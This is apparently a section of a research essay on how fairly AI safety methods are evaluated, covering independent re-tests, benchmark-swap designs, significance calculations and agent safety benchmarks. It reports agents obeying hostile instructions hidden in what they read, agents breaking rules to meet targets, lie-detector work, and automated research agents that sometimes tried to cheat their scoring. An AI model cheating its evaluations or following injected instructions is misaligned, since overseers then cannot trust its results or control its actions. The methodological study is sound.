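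Later work has mostly used the games to introduce new agents. Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, restrict an agent to actions that a specially trained language model classifies as acceptable. Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Stay Moral and Explore*, claim better play and less immoral behaviour than earlier approaches. Shi also led *Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games*, which presents a method for learning a person's values from a small amount of feedback. All three papers promote a new method, so their only neutral evidence would be scores for CMPS against the unmodified CALM agent, if they include both. No independent confirmation of the 39% figure turned up.

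### Outcomes for 13 methods

The table adds the earlier cases, including knowledge editing. "Held" would mean that others tested a paper's main claim, usually that its method beats the baselines in the paper, and got the same result. A later loss to a newer method does not count against that claim.

| Method and benchmark | Same-benchmark re-test | Other-benchmark re-test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
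| MeLLo (MQuAKE) | Only against newer methods | Only against a newer method | No independent test found |
| DeepEdit (MQuAKE-2002 and MQuAKE-Hard) | Beat MeLLo on two of five models, on another repaired version | None found | Held in part |
| GWalk (MQuAKE-Remastered) | None found | None found | No independent test found |
| ReFT-r1 (AxBench) | Only as a baseline for newer methods | None found | No independent test found |
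| RMU (WMDP) | Beat LLMU | Mixed results against LLMU and NPO | Held in part |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier (their true and false statements) | None found | Unreliable on negated statements | Did not hold |
| Unrelated questions (Pacchiardi and colleagues' lies) | None found | Worked on prompted lies, near chance on trained ones | Held in part |
| Honesty interventions (MASK) | None found | None found | No independent test found |
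| Did-You-Lie probe (UK testbed models) | None found | Lowest average of three probes in a contest | Did not hold |
| Confidence loss (weak-to-strong) | Small, uncertain gain at modest gaps | Extra datasets in the same re-test | Held in part |
| MDAS (RAVEL) | None found | Only DAS, in a test with a shared author | No independent test found |
| Interpretability agent (FIND) | None found | None found | No independent test found |
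| CMPS (Jiminy Cricket) | None found that is neutral | None found | No independent test found |

Seven of the 13 methods have had no independent test of their main claim. Of the other six, the claim held in part for four and did not hold for two. The papers are a convenience sample, so these counts don't show how joint papers fare in general. Other researchers re-test famous papers more often, and sometimes the authors help them do so. For example, OpenAI released code for weak-to-strong experiments and announced a $10 million grants programme alongside the paper. Less well-known methods probably have even fewer re-tests than the table suggests.

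Failures are also easier to publish than successful replications, so some methods with no recorded test may have passed several that nobody wrote up. "None found" means only that fairly brief searches found nothing. Four of the methods date from 2025 or 2026, and three of those have no recorded test, perhaps because others have had little time to test them.

Several of these outcomes are judgement calls. RMU would count as having held up if it were judged only on its original benchmark. The contest scored the Did-You-Lie probe on AUROC rather than balanced accuracy, so the probe failed a somewhat different test from the one it had passed. Two of the auditors who re-tested DeepEdit had worked on the method, so the re-test was not fully independent. Only six methods were tested, so reclassifying one changes any percentage by 17 points.

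## Designing a fair test, as an outsider or as the author

Seven of the 13 methods still need an independent test. Anyone who runs one can bias the result as easily as the original authors could, through the choice of data, comparison methods and metric. Using the choices made in another paper reduces this risk.

In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Christina Nießl and three colleagues took two papers that proposed methods for the same task and ran each method on the other paper's test. They did this for two biostatistics tasks: sorting cancer patients into subtypes using molecular data, and finding genes whose activity differs between two groups. They only used papers with public code that reproduced the published results, and they stopped at four papers because so many others failed this condition.

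| Method | Task | On its own authors' test | On the other paper's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Cancer subtypes | Clearly best of four | Fourth and sixth of eight on two measures |
| NEMO | Cancer subtypes | First or joint first on two of four measures | Still best |
| SFMEB | Gene activity | First in 13 of 15 settings | Last in 17 of 24 settings |
| MBCdeg | Gene activity | Good, but failed in some settings | Last in 10 of 15 settings |

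Three of the four methods did worse in another paper's test than in the paper that introduced them. Nießl and colleagues swapped the data, the competing methods and the measures separately, and the data made the most difference. The NEMO and PINSPlus papers both took cancer data from the same public archive, and the PINSPlus paper covered all ten of the NEMO paper's cancer types. On the PINSPlus paper's version of the data, PINSPlus found groups with significantly different survival for nine of those ten types. On the NEMO paper's version, it was among the three worst methods by nearly the same measure. The two teams had cleaned the data differently, which seems to account for most of the gap.

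Bias is only one possible reason for such a fall. Nießl and colleagues knew the methods less well than their developers did, so they may have chosen worse settings. The new test may also have missed what a method is good at. For example, SFMEB's developers stress that it doesn't need normalization, an error-prone step that makes samples comparable, but the test from the MBCdeg paper included no data where this mattered.

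NEMO, the method that held up, also had the least flexible test, because its developers added its results to a comparison of older methods they had already published. One success doesn't prove that setting the test first makes a result hold up, and four methods are too few to say how often results hold up after a swap.

### Swapping the tests of two safety papers

To use this design in AI safety, an outsider needs two papers that address the same fault. Suppose a second team also trains chatbots to keep correct answers when users object, and tests its method on a benchmark of its own. An outsider runs both methods on both benchmarks, with these invented results:

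| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 88% | 70% |
| Method B | 76% | 81% |

Each method wins on its own benchmark. The average home advantage is half the difference between the two home scores and the two away scores:

(88 + 81 − 70 − 76) / 2 = 11.5 points

Each method and each benchmark appears once among the home scores and once among the away scores, so the gap between home and away scores isn't affected if one method is better overall or one benchmark is easier. Averaged over both benchmarks, the methods score 79% and 78.5%, so a reader would have no reason to prefer either, although each paper could truthfully report that its method scored higher on its own benchmark.

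The 11.5 points may not all be bias, since each method may suit the kind of objection its team cares about. The outsider can look into this by reading the questions on which the two methods differ. The calculation also requires both benchmarks to use the same scale. If they don't, it is safer to compare each method's rank among the same set of rivals.

Cooney and colleagues tested their own testbed models with the unrelated-questions method from Pacchiardi and colleagues. The reverse test would run Cooney and colleagues' Did-You-Lie probe on the lies that Pacchiardi and colleagues collected. But many of those lies came from GPT-3.5, and a probe needs access to a model's activations, which OpenAI does not offer for that model. An outsider would have to collect similar lies from an open model, which would make the reverse test less exact.

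### Steps for an outsider

1. Reproduce the original number with the original code, data and model. Small differences are normal. Of the four biostatistics papers, only the PINSPlus one gave almost identical results, with one p-value out of place. For SFMEB, Nießl and colleagues found that a default in a software package had turned some AUC scores upside down. The error had helped the rivals, so correcting it increased SFMEB's lead.
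2. Choose the models, data, main measure and settings before seeing any new scores. Nießl and colleagues had two versions of MBCdeg to choose from, and picked one to focus on before running the swap.
3. Give every method the same tuning budget, as in the procedure for AxBench. If people score the outputs, hide which method produced each one.
4. Add at least one benchmark by people who proposed none of the methods.
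5. Report every result, including failed runs, and release the score for each item.

The plan for the second step should also cover how to handle problems, such as whether a failure to answer counts as wrong, since two of the unlearning papers handled this differently. Somebody who decides this after seeing the scores can choose the winner without noticing. *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist for such plans. Among other things, it covers the rules for including data, the tuning of each method, a backup plan for common problems, and a statement of how neutral the researchers are towards each method.

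An outsider who preregisters the plan can still plan an unfair test, and may do so if they have a rival method to promote. Copying the design of an earlier paper by other people reduces this risk, which is the main advantage of the swap.

### Is the difference larger than chance?

Suppose the outsider runs the new chatbot method and the older technique on the same 500 questions and gets 80% and 76%. Those totals leave out how often the two methods were right on the same questions:

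| | Older technique right | Older technique wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New method right | 340 | 60 |
| New method wrong | 40 | 60 |

Both methods were right or both were wrong on 400 of the questions, so only the other 100 can show which method is better. Of those, the new method alone was right on 60 and the older method alone was right on 40.

Difference = (60 − 40) / 500 = 4 points

Standard error = √(60 + 40 − (60 − 40)² / 500) / 500 = √99.2 / 500, or about 2.0 points

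95% interval = 4 ± 1.96 × 1.99, or about 0.1 to 7.9 points

The interval only just excludes zero, while an exact test of the 60–40 split gives a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Whether the result counts as significant therefore depends on which standard test the outsider picks, so it is better to report the interval and call the evidence weak.

If the outsider had only the two totals, the standard error would be about 2.6 points and the interval would run from −1.1 to 9.1. Authors who release results for each item therefore let others make a more precise comparison with no extra work.

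A test of 500 questions is also rather small. If the new method really were four points better, and the two methods gave different results on 20% of questions, the outsider would have only about a 50% chance of getting a significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 970 questions. Finding no significant difference with 500 questions therefore doesn't show that the methods are equally good.

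The interval covers only chance variation in which questions ended up in the test, not the difference between one team's questions and another's. Retraining a method can also change its score, so the outsider should train each method several times if possible.

To measure a method's average lead across benchmarks, researchers have to treat each benchmark as a single observation. Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier (2017), in *Towards evidence-based computational statistics*, compare datasets in a benchmark study to patients in a clinical trial. They calculate that detecting a three-point difference in error rates takes 43 datasets if the standard deviation of that difference across datasets is seven points. Few faults in language models have close to 43 benchmarks. Testing on two or three can show that a method works only on the benchmark it was introduced with, but can't establish a small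 average lead.

### Why one benchmark is not enough

A study from May 2026 seems to show how much can depend on the benchmark. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, compared the safety of 12 language models acting as agents, which means that they could use tools such as email. They used four benchmarks:

- AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful requests from its user.
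- AgentDojo and InjecAgent both measure whether it obeys hostile instructions hidden in the material it reads.
- ODCV-Bench measures whether it breaks rules to meet a performance target.

The table gives the scores for five of the models. Higher scores are less safe.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
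| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Grok 4.20 is the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 is the safest on ODCV-Bench and ties for the least safe on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured overall agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and got 0.10 (p = 0.94). Four random rankings would give a W of 0.25 on average, so they found no sign of agreement.

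Some disagreement between the benchmarks is expected because they cover three different risks. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests from its user may still follow instructions in a malicious email. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure the same risk, but ten of the 12 models scored zero on InjecAgent, so it is of little use for ranking them.

The AgentDojo scores also look odd. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed none of the hidden instructions on InjecAgent and apparently all of them on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues attribute this to very capable agents following every instruction, including hidden ones, and point out that the models rank similarly across most of AgentDojo's settings. But they calculated the score as one minus the benchmark's "security" value. If the software records a successful attack as a security value of 1, every AgentDojo score is reversed,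 and the models would still rank similarly across settings.

The conclusion depends heavily on which way round the AgentDojo scores are. Recalculating W from the published scores of the 11 models with complete results, with tied models sharing a rank, gives about 0.19, which is still below the random average. Reversing the AgentDojo column raises W to about 0.56, which random rankings would reach only about 1% of the time, so the benchmarks would agree fairly well. Reading a few AgentDojo transcripts would settle which direction is right. Until someone does, the study is shaky evidence that the benchmarks rank models in contradictory ways.

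It also ranks models rather than safety methods. The detector by Al Zami and colleagues is a closer example. It beat a standard probe on Liars' Bench but lost to it on the hidden data from Aletheia's Quest. An outsider who had used only one of those tests would have recommended the wrong detector for the other.

### What authors can do, and what it costs

Authors can take most of the same precautions before they publish. The costs in this table are rough estimates for the invented team of four with its 500 questions.

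| Step | Cost to a small team | Problem it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the benchmark before developing the method | A few hours, and less freedom to revise | Changing the test until the method wins |
| Have outsiders write 100 of the questions | About 17 hours of their time, at ten minutes a question | Training and test data in the same style |
| Keep 200 questions for a single final test | Fewer questions for development | Choosing settings by their test scores |
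| Add an existing benchmark | Half a day if the code works, several days if not | A method that works only at home |
| Ask rivals to tune their own methods | A few emails and several weeks of waiting | Badly run baselines |

Freezing the benchmark takes little work but is hard to do honestly. A team usually learns what a fault looks like by trying to fix it, and the early questions are often poor. It can treat those questions as development data, then write and freeze a new set once it understands the fault. If the team later finds a wrong answer in the key, it should rescore every method with the corrected key and report the scores before and after. A dated public copy of the benchmark lets a reviewer check what changed.

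Outside writers are most useful when the team also wrote the training data. They should get a short description of the fault, but not the team's own examples, which they might imitate. The cost depends mostly on how much expertise the questions require. The WMDP questions cost about $50 each, so 100 similar ones would cost about $5,000. If two methods disagree on 20% of those 100 questions, the standard error of one's lead over the other is about 4.5 points. The team could then detect the loss of a 21-point lead, but couldn't tell a four-point lead from none. A team that can't find outside writers can ask another group to run the final comparison, which guards against careless baselines but leaves the team's style in the questions.

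The held-out test costs no money, but the team has to resist going back to tuning after a disappointing score. The team can make this easier by giving the test file to a colleague outside the project, who runs the test on request and counts the runs.

Nießl and colleagues suggest an "external validation design", in which researchers finish the trial and error on their method and then test it using a whole design from earlier work, including its data, competing methods and metrics. There may be no earlier design that fits a new fault, but one for a related fault can still show whether the method does harm elsewhere. For example, the chatbot team could use an existing test of whether models accept valid corrections, because its method may have made the chatbot stubborn.

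Inviting rivals is the slowest step and the one a small team controls least. The rivals may be busy, or may use what they learn to publish first. A simpler option is to send them the planned settings and a deadline for objections. Nießl and colleagues cite one comparison whose authors included the developers of every method, and another whose authors contacted developers to check that the methods had been run properly. They also note that the scores experts get may be less relevant than those ordinary users would get without the developer's help. If rivals take part, the paper should also report the scores at the recommended settings.

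A team that can take only one of the more demanding steps should probably test on other people's data. In the swap experiment, changing the data altered the rankings far more than changing the baselines did, although the paired papers shared some baselines. A team whose main claim is that its method beats a particular older one has more reason to start with the baselines, since the re-tests on AxBench suggest that some baselines there were weak.

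Reviewers have less time and can't run most of these checks themselves. They can ask who tuned the competing methods and, if the paper omits them, request the freeze date, the number of final runs and the item-level results. Asking for a new human-written dataset during a short review period is less reasonable, and a more modest claim may be a better remedy than another experiment.

### Separating the roles: automated researchers

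*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) used several of these precautions together. AI agents invented training methods to fix ten faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs) and leaking private information. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel. For each attempt, an agent wrote a training program that could run for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the trained model.

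The human researchers chose the ten faults and, for each, three to five public benchmarks that the agents had to improve on at the same time. They combined the gains with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one benchmark unimproved. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

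For each fault, the researchers held out another benchmark, which the agents were never shown or told about. The method that led on the target benchmarks beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten faults. From the leading methods for each fault, the researchers then picked the one with the best held-out score and tested it on larger models and with Petri, an open-source tool that holds simulated conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour. They therefore describe the held-out benchmark as a validation set for that choice and Petri as the real test, a distinction that many papers miss. On Petri, the selected method did better than no training in almost every case.

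Chen and colleagues also had the agents improve on only one benchmark, and the gains didn't generalize. This result is more relevant than the agent rankings to a small team deciding whether to add an existing benchmark, because it concerns methods that a developer has tuned to a test.

The precautions still left some gaps. The agents saw the scores, and picking the best of about 150 methods by score is a form of overfitting. Chen and colleagues say that an agent cannot overfit a benchmark because it never sees the test questions, but they acknowledge that picking the best method this way biases the best score upwards. The agents also sometimes tried to cheat. According to Anthropic, a monitor that was another copy of the same model found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

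The comparison with people is much weaker than the comparison with no training. Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers for ideas and gave them up to eight hours, with no chance to see a score and try again. On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average over several runs, while the human ideas closed 20% on average. This compares the best of many attempts with an average single attempt, which is why Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison. Against the best human idea, Anthropic puts the agents' advantage at only 20%.

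Anthropic has released the code, so other teams can repeat the experiment with their own held-out benchmarks. This would be worthwhile because the same team chose the targets and all of the hidden tests. Agents are also cheap enough that a small team can afford a lot of tuning. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, not counting the hardware for training. A held-out test is more necessary for a team that can try 150 methods in two days than for one that tries five.

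### What journals and conferences ask for

Peters, Brenner and colleagues (2018) take the strictest view in *Putting benchmarks in their rightful place*, an editorial for *PLOS Computational Biology*. They call benchmarks tied to specific tools "potentially suspect" and introduce a type of article for benchmarks alone. Under their suggested criteria for reviewers, authors should leave out any new tool they developed alongside the benchmark, because it is almost certain to do well, or state the problem prominently if they include it.

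Leaving the method out makes sense in a field with dozens of existing tools to compare. But a benchmark for a newly described fault in a language model could then have only an untrained model to test. The prominent warning suits most safety papers better. It needs only one sentence, which belongs in the abstract, where people who are only looking for a method will see it.

NeurIPS leaves more to the authors, asking them to choose a track based on their paper's main contribution. They can't submit the same paper to two tracks or switch later. The FAQ (NeurIPS, 2026) gives the example of a paper that tests language models on legal tasks. If the test is the main contribution, the paper can go to the Evaluations & Datasets track. If the results mainly support a new legal model, it can go to the main track.

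A joint paper therefore has to present one half as secondary, and reviewers may look less closely at that half. The NeurIPS track for evaluations requires authors to submit working code if their main contribution is something like a benchmark suite. Authors who present the same benchmark as support for a new method would submit to the main track, which doesn't have this rule, though reviewers there could still ask for the code. NeurIPS also lets authors keep a private held-out set if the public part of the dataset is the main contribution.

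The track may do more for joint papers after they are published. In its 2026 call for papers, NeurIPS invites audits, reproductions and stress tests of earlier evaluations, as well as negative results, and says a submission need not introduce a new model or outperform earlier work. An outsider who finds that a method's lead disappears on other data now has a prominent place to publish that result. The first decisions under these rules were due on September 24, 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the rules have led to more re-tests.

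Lange and colleagues want authors to describe their results differently, and they argue that readers should treat a method's first evaluation as provisional in nearly every case, even if the authors were careful. Nobody yet knows enough about a new method to plan a decisive test of it, its creators are not neutral, and what they know about the data has probably shaped the method. Publishing a plan in advance doesn't remove any of these problems. Lange and colleagues surveyed 115 articles in two biostatistics journals and found that 106 (92%) evaluated a method that the same article proposed, and only one stated explicit hypotheses.

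If the first evaluation is provisional, a small team has less to do than the list of precautions might suggest. The team doesn't need to settle whether its method beats every rival. It can report what it tried, including the versions that failed, and release the code and item-level results. A later group can then run the decisive comparison without rebuilding the experiment.
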